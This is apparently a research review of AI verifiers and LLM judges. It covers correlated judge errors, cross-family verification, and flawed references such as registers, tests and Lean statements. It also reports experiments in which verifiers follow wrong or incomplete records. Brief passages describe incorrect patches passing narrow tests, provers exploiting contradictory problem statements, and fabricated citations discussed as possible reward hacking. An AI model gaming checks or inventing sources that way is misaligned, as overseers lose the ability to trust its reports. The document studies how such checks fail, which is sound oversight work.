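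A verifier's false acceptance rate goes out of date when a builder upgrades the generator, even if the verifier stays the same. Upgrading the verifier as well doesn't necessarily solve the problem. GPT-4o had little advantage over a much smaller verifier when the generator was strong.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Adding judges from different companies may not solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The judges read a premise and a hypothesis and decided whether the premise supported the hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither, which is nearly the same as checking whether a source backs a claim. The gold label was the majority view of 100 people.

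The number of independent judges to which a panel is equivalent is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli measured an average of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

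A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would reach about 94%. On another set of items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points, although a builder would need gold labels to know which judge was best. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

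Agreement among the judges was also weak evidence that a verdict was right. The judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Some of these "errors" are debatable, since the items came from a collection known for disagreement among human readers. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the readers agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

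Repeated votes from a single model have a similar limit. In Peng and colleagues' tests of rubric checking, most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. The remaining errors are mostly ones the model makes every time.

Judges that work differently can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares ordinary language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. In the cases where a decision model called Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the figure would have been 50.3%. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

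Here too, the gold labels may account for part of the overlap. Many of the tasks asked for a rating on a scale, and on most of these Jev and all the language models gave lower ratings than the human raters. The raters may have followed conventions that were missing from the instructions. If so, some of the judges' shared errors come from incomplete instructions, which better wording could fix.

### Does a different model family help?

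Jin and colleagues found that models prefer their own errors, which is a good reason to use a different model as the verifier. The finding is weaker evidence for the common advice that the verifier should come from a different model family, meaning another developer's line of models.

Gorbett and colleagues tested the effect of model family using 15 open models from five families and five sets of true and false claims. They read each model's judgment with two types of probe, which are small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

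| Probe | Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Difference of averages | False claims both accept | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | Error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression | False claims both accept | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation with both probes, but shared false acceptance fell by less than one point with one probe and rose slightly with the other. Part of the reason is that two families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When the researchers left them out, shared false acceptance was 8.4% for both kinds of pair with logistic regression, but still differed with the other probe, at 9.8% and 8.9%.

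The benefit is so small because, by the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of shared false acceptance, and the rest comes from the models' individual error rates. The table below uses invented error rates with the correlations from the first probe. The first verifier accepts 20% of false claims in every row.

| Second verifier | Accepts of false claims | Error correlation | Both accept |
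|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different family, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
| Same family, more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |

A verifier from a different model family helps if it is equally accurate, but an error rate five points higher cancels most of the gain. A more accurate verifier from the same family works just as well.

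This evidence is limited because the probes judged fixed claims, whereas a real verifier reads another model's writing, where errors may be more strongly correlated. But Kohli's experiment used written verdicts and also found little difference between pairs from the same family, with an error correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different families, with 0.39. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60.

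Peng and colleagues seem to have found that verifiers mostly make different mistakes from one another. They compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and reported an average overlap of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. They conclude that strong verifiers are not interchangeable.

A low overlap between two models' errors can still be well above chance, because accurate models make few errors that could overlap. The three models' accuracy suggests error rates of roughly 5–9% on reports and 11–15% on logs. If overlap means the cases both models got wrong as a share of the cases either got wrong, independent errors would overlap by about 4% on reports and 7% on logs. The reported overlaps are three to four times as high, which implies an error correlation of a little over 0.2, not far from the 0.26 in the probe experiment. If overlap instead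 means the share of one model's errors that another repeats, the correlation is nearer 0.1.

The two experiments also count different errors. Peng and colleagues include false alarms as well as false acceptances. On coding logs, the other two models were more lenient than GPT-5.4. A false alarm and a false acceptance can't happen on the same case, so a strict model and a lenient one will share few errors. Two lenient models could still share many false acceptances.

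The tasks also differ. In a rubric check, the model must find evidence in a long text, and different models may miss different passages. The claims in the probe experiment included popular misconceptions, which models can all learn from similar training text. A second model family may be more useful for catching missed evidence than for catching shared misconceptions, but neither experiment tested this directly.

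A second model does add some information about whether an answer is correct. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) scores one model's answer by how improbable its words are according to a second model. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, this score ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for a score based on the generator's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. In one pair, Qwen-7B's score reached 90% on OLMo-7B's answers, while OLMo-7B's own uncertainty did no better than guessing.

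However, the generator's own uncertainty did at least as well on some questions that asked models to recall or look up a fact. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The best pairs on the knowledge questions included a pair of Qwen models of different sizes, so the benefit didn't require models from different families.

In the probe experiment, shared false acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, which may be the most useful result for a builder. Testing a few candidate pairs on the kind of claims they will check is a better guide to choosing one than who developed the models.

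Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors that needs no gold labels. Two models each judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, the test can't distinguish them from two models that are right, so it gives a minimum number of shared errors and can miss most of them.

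### Why new evidence can help where a second opinion does not

Two models that answer from memory can be wrong for the same reason. A lookup can also fail, for instance because the verifier searches for the wrong plant, but that error has little to do with why the generator wrote "1987". New evidence can therefore lower both the verifier's error rate and the correlation. If a lookup reduces the second verifier's false acceptance rate in the table above from 20% to 5%, and the correlation to 0.1, only 1.9% of false claims pass both verifiers. Han likewise recommends changing the source of evidence or using tools, instead of adding gates, once the correlation is high.

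The evidence has to bear on the specific point in dispute. Jin and colleagues' verifiers were given the medical image and still accepted most wrong answers. The researchers also had the models solve each question again without the first answer, a common way to prevent it from influencing the second. In 79.0% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the new one matched it or was compatible with it. Hiding the first answer removed its influence, but the model still had the same weaknesses and was processing the same image.

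A narrower check worked better. If the new answer differed from the first, the system turned the difference into a small question about the image, such as which side a shadow is on. A new session of the same model answered that question without seeing either earlier answer, and a fixed rule then decided whether the reply supported the first answer. The check withdrew 2,809 of the false acceptances (23.9%) and 1,064 of the correct ones (12.1%). The gain is modest, partly because the check doesn't run when the model repeats its original error.

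The check worked with the same model and the same image. It helped because the verdict now depended on an observation that could contradict the answer. For a written report, the verifier can similarly ask "What opening year does the register give?" and compare the result with the claim, instead of asking whether "1987" seems right. It can use the same model as the generator, as long as it actually opens the register. It will still pass the wrong year if the register has the same error.

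## Why a verdict inherits the errors of its reference standard

A verifier that opens the register no longer depends on its memory, but it now depends on the register. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The verifier reaches a verdict by comparing the claim with its reference standard.
2. It has no other access to the fact that the claim is about.
3. So where the reference standard is wrong, a verifier that follows it faithfully passes a false claim that matches the error, and flags the true claim.

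In the plant example, a wrong entry of 412 made the verifier pass a false headcount, and a wrong entry of 397 made it flag a true one. The conclusion applies to a language model, a short program or a human clerk, because it doesn't depend on how the verifier makes the comparison.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a new diagnostic test by comparing its results with those of an established one. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, point out that this method assumes the established test is always right, so every disagreement counts as an error by the new test. They describe a study of chest scans for COVID-19 that used a single laboratory test for the virus as its reference. That test can miss early infections, and when it missed one that the scan had detected, the study counted the scan as wrong. The study found that the scans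 correctly cleared only 25% of uninfected patients, a figure that its researchers thought might be too low. An agent that returns a "contradicted" verdict likewise attributes the disagreement to an error in the claim.

### How accurate can a verdict be?

Take a claim that is either true or false, such as "the plant had a valid permit on 1 March". Let r be the probability that the reference gives the right answer, and f the probability that the verifier applies the reference correctly. Assume that the verifier's mistakes are independent of the reference's errors. The verdict is right if the reference is right and the verifier applies it correctly, or if the reference is wrong and the verifier misapplies it, so that the two errors cancel out. The probability of a right verdict is therefore

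f·r + (1 − f)(1 − r),

which is the same as

r − (1 − f)(2r − 1).

If r is above one half, 2r − 1 is positive, so the verifier's mistakes can only lower accuracy. Accuracy is at most r, which it reaches when the verifier is perfect.

| Reference right | Verifier applies it correctly 90% of the time | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74.0% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| 96% | 86.8% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| 99% | 89.2% | 98.0% | 99.0% |

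If the register is right 96% of the time and the verifier 99%, making the verifier perfect raises accuracy by less than one percentage point, while improving the register to 99% raises it by almost three. But the formula treats f and r alike, so an inaccurate verifier limits accuracy just as an inaccurate register does.

The value of r depends on the claims being checked, not just on the share of correct entries in the reference. Suppose a report gives a headcount of 412, the register lists 397 and the true number is 405. The register is wrong, but an agent that checks the report against it will still correctly reject the report's figure. A register with many small errors can therefore be good for catching invented numbers but poor for confirming exact ones.

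Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that developers use to reward models during training. They separate errors by the checker from errors in what it checks against, and note that a better judge fixes only the first kind. In one of the studies, a weak judge's error rate grew when it applied medical checklists, but a strong judge's did not. Yet judges that didn't use the checklists still preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. Those judges have their own biases, but the result suggests that the checklists rewarded the wrong things.

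### When both agents use the same records

Suppose a generator writes a report with 1,000 claims. It copies 950 of them faithfully from a set of records, and 4% of these records are wrong, so 38 of the copied claims are false. It invents the other 50, all of which are false. A verifier then checks the report against the same records. It catches 90% of the invented claims and raises no false alarms.

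| Check | Claims passed | False claims among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 88 |
| Verifier that catches 90% of inventions | 955 | 43 |
| Perfect verifier | 950 | 38 |
| Verifier that catches 90% of inventions, half as many record errors | 955 | 24 |

The check is worth having because it removes 45 of the 88 false claims. But 38 of the 43 that remain were copied from errors in the records. A perfect verifier would remove only 5 more, while halving the errors in the records would remove 19. The reader can't tell the 38 from the 912 true claims copied from the records, because all 950 have a "supported" verdict and an accurate citation.

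Errors in the records matter even more when the generator is better. If it invents only 5 claims and copies 995 from the records, about 40 of the copies are false. The verifier removes four or five of the 45 false claims, and almost all of the rest come from the records.

Now suppose the generator takes the 950 claims from a different source that is entirely correct. The verifier, still using the faulty records, flags 38 true claims. These false alarms are a nuisance, but a person who investigates them can find the errors in the records. But if the verifier is a critic, its feedback will direct the generator to replace 38 true statements with false ones. If the generator complies, its report will become less accurate and the verifier will approve it.

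The most extreme case of shared records is a reference that the generator produced. The weaker model in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* accepted a wrong answer in the document-ranking task because it relied on such a reference. The stronger model avoided the mistake by checking only that the agent's log reported line 14 as the fifth-best match, without asserting that the ranking was right.

Medical researchers call it incorporation bias when a test's results help determine the reference it is judged against. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study of scans for detecting faults in shunts, tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The study counted a shunt as faulty if surgeons decided to operate, but the surgeons had seen the scans before deciding. The scans were therefore partly judged against themselves, which makes them look more accurate than they are.

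### What if the verifier knows better?

One objection to the argument is that a language model can use information from its training as well as the register. It may reject a claim that a small plant has 4,120 workers as implausible, even though the register gives the same figure. The model then departs from the register more often where the register is wrong, so the independence assumption fails and accuracy can exceed r.

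This works only if the verifier rarely overrides correct entries. Suppose it overrides a share d of the wrong answers that the reference gives and a share e of the right ones, and otherwise follows the reference. Its accuracy is

r(1 − e) + (1 − r)d,

which is higher than r only if d/e is greater than r/(1 − r). With a reference that is right 96% of the time, the verifier must be more than 24 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

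For example, a reference that gives the wrong answer to 40 of 1,000 yes-or-no claims is 96% accurate. A verifier that overrides half of those wrong answers corrects 20. If it also overrides 3% of the 960 right answers, it introduces about 29 errors, and accuracy falls to 95.1%. If it overrides only 1% of them, it introduces about 10, and accuracy rises to 97.0%. To improve on this reference, the verifier must override wrong answers at more than 24 times the rate at which it overrides right ones. With a reference that is only 80% accurate, that ratio only has to exceed 4, so a verifier's own knowledge is most useful when the reference is poor.

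That knowledge is also a kind of reference standard. It comes from training text, which has errors and goes out of date, and nobody can look up an entry or see when it was last revised. It is weakest on obscure facts, such as the headcount of a single factory, for which a register is most likely to be needed. A safer design has the verifier report both that the register supports the claim and that the entry looks implausible, and leaves the decision to a person.

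### Do more sources solve the problem?

The verifier could also consult several sources. Pavlou and colleagues list a similar remedy in medicine, which is to combine several tests into one reference standard. How well this works depends on where the sources got their information.

In a variation of the earlier example, the 950 copied claims are all yes-or-no claims, and the verifier passes a claim only if a second register also supports it. The second register, like the first, is wrong on 4% of entries.

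| Second register | False claims passed, of 38 | True claims flagged, of 912 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled independently | 2 | 36 |
| Three quarters of its entries copied from the first | 29 | 9 |
| All of its entries copied from the first | 38 | 0 |

An independent second register catches nearly all of the errors in the first but raises 36 false alarms. A complete copy of the first register catches none of the errors because the two never disagree, and this agreement makes the worst choice of second source look the most reassuring.

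Copies can be hard to recognise. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of mathematics problems for testing AI provers. One of them, miniF2F, exists in at least five widely used versions with undocumented corrections and an unclear history. If these versions all state a problem the same way, this may only mean that nobody has changed the original wording. A verifier that counts how many sources agree should therefore first trace them to their origins.

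If independent sources disagree, the verifier also needs a rule for which one to believe, such as preferring the payroll to the register or the newer document to the older one. That rule becomes part of the reference standard, and if it is wrong, the verifier will again reject the better answer.

### Tests are references too

Running code shows what a program does, and checking a proof shows whether each step follows. The verifier still needs a reference that specifies which behaviour is right or which theorem somebody wanted to prove.

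Suppose a program calculates sales tax, and a test checks that the tax on a €100 sale is €19. If the legal rate is 20%, the test passes a program that uses the wrong rate and fails one that uses the right rate, however many times it is run. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, discuss this as the test-oracle problem, the question of where the expected result comes from. It may come from an existing test, a newly written one, another program or a human reviewer, and each can be wrong. They warn that a new test can be based on the same misunderstanding that produced the faulty code. An early repair system was used on the interpreter for the language PHP, and the repaired interpreter helped to judge its own tests.

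A test can also be correct but too narrow. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a task to change how `escape()`, a function in the website-building framework Django, formats text. One incorrect patch passed every test because the tests checked only the output of `escape()` and never ran `urlize()`, a function for processing web addresses that also needed to change.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes developers' tests as "necessary but insufficient", meaning that a correct patch must pass them but an incorrect one may pass too. However, some tests can also fail a correct patch. Wu, Feng and colleagues note that a test may require a particular error message from the developer's own solution, and so reject another valid one. They cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches had different code from the developer's patch, so a check that required the same code would have rejected about a quarter of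 the correct patches.

With more tests, a checker may accept less incorrect code but reject more correct code. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80-fold reduced models' measured success rates by up to 28.9%. In another study, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected even the patch known to be correct.

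### Specifications and theorem statements

A formal specification describes the required behaviour in mathematical language. A program can then prove that code meets the specification for every permitted input, including those no test tries. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, wrote specifications for 500 real software problems and found that about a quarter of the patches that passed all the tests were still faulty.

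One of these problems concerned a plotting library that cut off parts of a chart. The specification requires a box that contains every point and whose four sides each touch a point. If its writer had included only the first condition, a box a thousand times too large would satisfy the specification, and the proof would still be valid.

When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct specification, it solved 95.1% of the problems, up from 85.0% without one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. The most common fault in its specifications was covering only part of the required behaviour. The paper reports that 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit, but it also gives failure rates of 51% for solved problems and 92% for unsolved ones, which would put the overall pass rate below half. Either way, the model often proved its code correct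 against a faulty specification. The researchers acknowledge that no formal guarantee can establish that a specification matches what people meant by an informal request.

For a mathematical proof, the reference is the statement of the theorem. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a small program called the kernel can check step by step. In the formula above, the kernel brings f very close to 1, so nearly all the remaining risk lies in r. Lean's reference manual says that the system can establish that somebody has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

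The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 shows how people deal with errors in a reference. The hypothesis is that every point where the zeta function equals zero has real part ½, except the known cases −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had carefully checked the formal version of this statement. Two programs then confirmed that the 17 million lines of code proved exactly that version, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

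A critic objected that one condition inside the proof was trivially true by definition. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the condition was there. But a trivial intermediate step doesn't invalidate a proof that the kernel has correctly checked. The kernel can't catch a mistake in the theorem's statement, however, because it has nothing to compare the statement with.

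Such mistakes can cause either kind of error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The formal version does not exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, it is false, and Lean would reject any proof of it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that the conditions in an earlier version of one problem contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing the intended mathematics.

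Somebody therefore has to read the statement, which may be much less work than reading the proof. Stating the Riemann hypothesis in Lean takes a few lines, given the library's definitions. But Xena notes that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. An accurate statement can also cover less than a reader expects. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

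### Wrong, outdated, incomplete and ambiguous references

A reference standard can be defective in four ways, which need different repairs. The table uses as its example the claim that the plant employed 412 people at the end of 2025.

| Defect | What the register contains | What a faithful verifier does | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 412 for the end of 2025, when the true number was 397 | Passes the false claim | Correct the entry |
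| Outdated | 412, which was right a year earlier | Passes the claim if it overlooks the date | Get a newer entry |
| Incomplete | No entry for the plant | Abstains | Add another source |
| Ambiguous | "412 workers", with no indication of whether agency staff count | Gives a verdict that depends on its reading | Define the term |

A **wrong** reference was incorrect from the start. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one in a problem about the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, the problem gives the solutions as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, but the correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. For example, x = 1 and y = 4 solve the equation and give u = 2. The correct formula includes this solution with n = 1, but the published one excludes it. A verifier that used the published formula would reject a right answer even if it did the algebra correctly.

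An **outdated** reference was once right, so whether it causes an error depends on the date the claim is about. The same register entry can correctly support "412 at the end of 2024" and wrongly support "412 at the end of 2025". How old a reference can safely be depends on how quickly the fact changes. A plant's headcount can change within weeks, while its opening year stays the same. Pavlou and colleagues make this point about medical tests, where a delay of a few days between two tests may be acceptable for a chronic disease but not for an acute one. Formal references can also become outdated, since a Lean statement can change its meaning when the library's maintainers revise a definition.

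When a reference is **incomplete**, the verifier can avoid an error by abstaining, which leaves open whether the claim is true. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) points out that in FEVER, a collection of claims for testing fact-checkers, the label "not enough information" means not enough information in Wikipedia. A verifier built to reject every claim the reference doesn't mention raises false alarms, and one built to pass every claim the reference doesn't contradict accepts fabrications. A test suite usually has no way to abstain, so it reports a pass even if it never tested the behaviour that matters, as with the Django patch.

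An ambiguous reference can lead two careful verifiers to opposite verdicts without either misreading it. For example, if a reference states how many workers a plant has, one verifier may count agency staff as workers and the other may not. More evidence about the plant won't settle this, because they disagree about what "workers" means.

The first sign of any of these defects is often a disagreement whose cause someone has to find. *AutoVerifier* (2026) examines 80 cases in which its verifier disagreed with the label in a test set. It sorts them into verifier errors, which call for a better verifier, and three groups that do not: ambiguous or underspecified references, questions with several valid answers, and probable errors in the label or reference.

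## What verifiers do when the reference is wrong, outdated or incomplete

A verifier that follows its reference faithfully repeats the reference's errors. A language model may instead reject a wrong entry that contradicts what it learned in training, or detect a missing one from other evidence. Two experiments from 2026 tested this, and their results seem to conflict. Models often disregarded a wrong reference answer in one experiment, but in the other they relied on an incomplete record even though the documents they were given contained evidence of what was missing.

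### When the reference answer is wrong

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to decide whether answers to questions were correct according to the reference answers provided. They took about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ (which covers science), and about 450 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time.

They then replaced the correct reference answers with wrong ones in two ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same set, so the number of University of California campuses might change from 10 to 126. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, so the reference might state that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. They chose wrong answers that conflicted with what the models had learned.

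Each model graded a true answer and a false answer that matched the wrong reference. To follow the instructions, it had to accept the false answer and reject the true one. The table shows the results, in percent, for six of the models on SciQ with random swaps.

| Verifier | Accuracy, correct reference | Accuracy, wrong reference | False answers accepted, wrong reference | True answers accepted, wrong reference |
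|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 76.9 |

GPT-4o rejected about 86% of both kinds of answer (last two columns), which is why its 49.8% is close to what guessing would give. It seems to have required an answer to be true and to match the reference, which no answer could do when the reference was wrong. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B mostly accepted answers that met either condition. Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B accepted most of the true answers and rejected most of the false ones, so they judged by the truth more often than by the reference.

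Lee and colleagues count every departure from the reference as an error. If verdicts are judged instead by whether the answer is true, GPT-4o was right to reject the false answers but wrong to reject the true ones, so about half of its verdicts are wrong by either standard. GPT-5 followed the instructions almost exactly, so it passed nearly every false answer that matched a wrong reference.

Lee and colleagues attribute the departures from the reference to the models' own knowledge, and several results support this explanation. When the wrong reference matched what a model already believed, the model's accuracy hardly fell. Accuracy also fell less for fast-changing facts, which models know less well, than for stable ones. The researchers read 50 cases that GPT-4o graded correctly at first but incorrectly when asked to reason before grading. In all 50, it relied on its own knowledge in its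 reasoning. In one, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the model rejected a matching answer because the enemy is Shere Khan.

Models followed plausible wrong references much more often than random ones. On SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy was 77.1% with plausible swaps and 49.8% with random ones, while Llama-3.3-70B's was 78.8% and 36.2%. A real register is more likely to contain a believable wrong number than an absurd one, so the random swaps probably overstate how often a verifier would reject an error in one.

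Changing the prompt helped only partly. On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 48.7 points with the standard prompt and by 34.1 points when the prompt told it to rely solely on the reference. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points. With plausible swaps, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

#### Does a more capable model follow the reference?

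Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity does not remove the problem, based mainly on comparisons between models of different sizes from the same family. On NQ-Open with random swaps, for instance, accuracy fell by 30.4 points for Qwen-2.5-32B and by 23.7 points for Qwen-2.5-7B.

But GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points across the eight combinations of question set and swap type, while GPT-4o's fell by at least 8.4 points in every one. Of the two Qwen models trained to reason, the larger one also did better, losing 13.8 points on SciQ with random swaps while the smaller one lost 40.0.

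The conclusion therefore holds for parameter count in models that answer without reasoning first, but not for capability in general. The experiment can't show what made GPT-5 different, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many ways. Asking a model to reason is not enough on its own to make it follow the reference, since GPT-4o departed from absurd references even more often when asked to reason.

### When the record has a gap

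A reference can also mislead a verifier by leaving something out. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether models notice when an answer cites an outdated document. They used RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards, because the publisher keeps an index of which RFC replaced which. For example, an answer that recommends RFC 6312, which gave advice on mobile networks in July 2011, is outdated because RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title.

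The researchers selected 48 such replacements. For each, a verifier saw the question, the answer, and the title, date and abstract of both documents. The researchers had deleted any sentence in the abstracts that announced the replacement, so the verifier had to infer it. In some runs, the verifier also received a line from a record of replacements showing whether the cited document was still in force.

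They then removed half of the 48 replacements from the record. For these 24 gap cases, the record listed the outdated document as "in force".

Three kinds of correct answer served as controls:

- **The newer document:** the answer cited the replacement.
- **An earlier date:** the answer cited the older document, but the question asked about a date before the replacement existed.
- **An update:** the answer cited an older document from a different pair, in which the newer document amended the older one without replacing it.

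A verifier that objected to every old document would catch all the outdated citations but fail the last two controls. This happened in a pilot, where Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations but also flagged 43 of 48 answers that were correct for an earlier date. A catch counted only if the verifier said that another document had replaced the cited one.

With a complete record, each of the four verifiers caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A short program that looked up each document would catch all 48, so we learn little about the verifiers from this result. The gap cases are more informative, and the table gives the number caught out of 24.

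| Verifier | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every verifier caught fewer gap cases when the record was added, even though adding it removed no evidence. In 75 of the 77 misses under the "in force" wording, the verifier passed the answer without objection. Gemini passed an answer citing RFC 1142 even though the newer document was titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic".

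The phrase "no replacement recorded" was true, but with it verifiers still missed most of the errors they had stopped catching. A verifier can therefore go wrong because a record is incomplete, even if nothing in it is false.

#### What a warning changes

When the record was labelled as unverified, or came with a warning that it was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most or all of their lost catches. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13. False alarms also returned. The next table covers all 48 outdated citations, and counts false alarms on the 48 answers that cited an updated document still in force.

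| Verifier | Texts only | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 caught, 6 false alarms | 25 caught, 0 false alarms | 46 caught, 6 false alarms |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 caught, 8 false alarms | 33 caught, 0 false alarms | 47 caught, 8 false alarms |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 caught, 9 false alarms | 33 caught, 4 false alarms | 41 caught, 7 false alarms |
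| Gemma 4 26B | 31 caught, 6 false alarms | 23 caught, 0 false alarms | 29 caught, 1 false alarm |

The record was right about all 48 updated documents, so verifiers that weighed it against the texts case by case would have had little reason to raise more false alarms. Shah and colleagues therefore suspect that the warning made the first three verifiers switch from relying on the record to relying on the texts. Even so, these three did at least as well with the record and the warning as with the texts alone, because the record still listed half of the replacements.

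Half is a lot to be missing, and an incomplete record can still be better than none. Let m be the share of replacements missing from the record. Gemini caught all the listed replacements and 1 in 24 of the missing ones, so with the record and no warning it would catch

1 − (23/24)m

of the outdated citations. From the texts alone, it caught 43 of 48, or 90%. The two are equal when m is about 11%, so at these rates the record helps Gemini catch more as long as fewer than about one replacement in nine is missing. The same calculation gives about 7% for GPT-5.5, and between 30% and 40% for Claude and Gemma, which caught fewer outdated citations from the texts. These are rough figures from a small test, and they leave out the record's other benefit, which is fewer false alarms.

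#### How far the result can be trusted

Twenty-four cases per verifier is a small sample, so the researchers repeated the test with a second random choice of missing replacements. Twelve of the 24 cases were also in the first test. With the incomplete record, catches fell from 22 to 4 for Gemini, 24 to 10 for GPT-5.5, 19 to 12 for Claude and 17 to 0 for Gemma. The incomplete record didn't help any verifier in either test catch a gap case it had missed from the texts.

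The direction of the effect is fairly well established for these four models, but its size is not. In the pilot, Claude kept 10 of the 11 gap cases it had caught from the texts, mainly because different replacements were missing. Claude's recovery after the warning was also not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

The documents may have made the task unusually easy. A replacement RFC often repeats its predecessor's title and much of its abstract, and the verifiers seem to have treated this resemblance as evidence of replacement. Working from the texts alone, Gemma caught 29 of 33 replacements with nearly identical titles but only 2 of 15 with different ones. Every false alarm on an updated document involved nearly identical titles. A contract amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes, so a verifier might miss more amendments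 even without a misleading record.

Some of the false alarms are also debatable. All four verifiers flagged RFC 6810, which the index lists as in force. But RFC 8210 introduced a newer version of the same protocol, and someone asking which document to use might well prefer that one.

### When a missing entry looks like a fabrication

In the RFC test, the verifiers took a missing entry to mean that nothing had replaced the document, so they accepted false claims. A verifier can make the opposite mistake, a false alarm, if it can't find a real cited work in its index and concludes that the work doesn't exist.

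In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) checked 40,840 citations that twelve open models gave in answer to questions about US federal court cases, science and medicine. An automatic checker searched several databases of papers and court decisions and labelled 21.7% of the citations real, 42.9% fabricated and 35.4% unverifiable. Its labels agreed with a human's on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not tell a work that does not exist from one its databases do not cover. It also could not judge whether a real work supported the claim.

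How strongly a missing entry suggests that a citation is invented depends on the index and the generator. The table is based on a hypothetical set of 1,000 citations and an index that never lists an invented work.

| Real citations | Invented citations | Share of real works in the index | Citations not found | Share of those that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 80% | 280 | 64% |
| 900 | 100 | 95% | 145 | 31% |
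| 980 | 20 | 95% | 69 | 71% |

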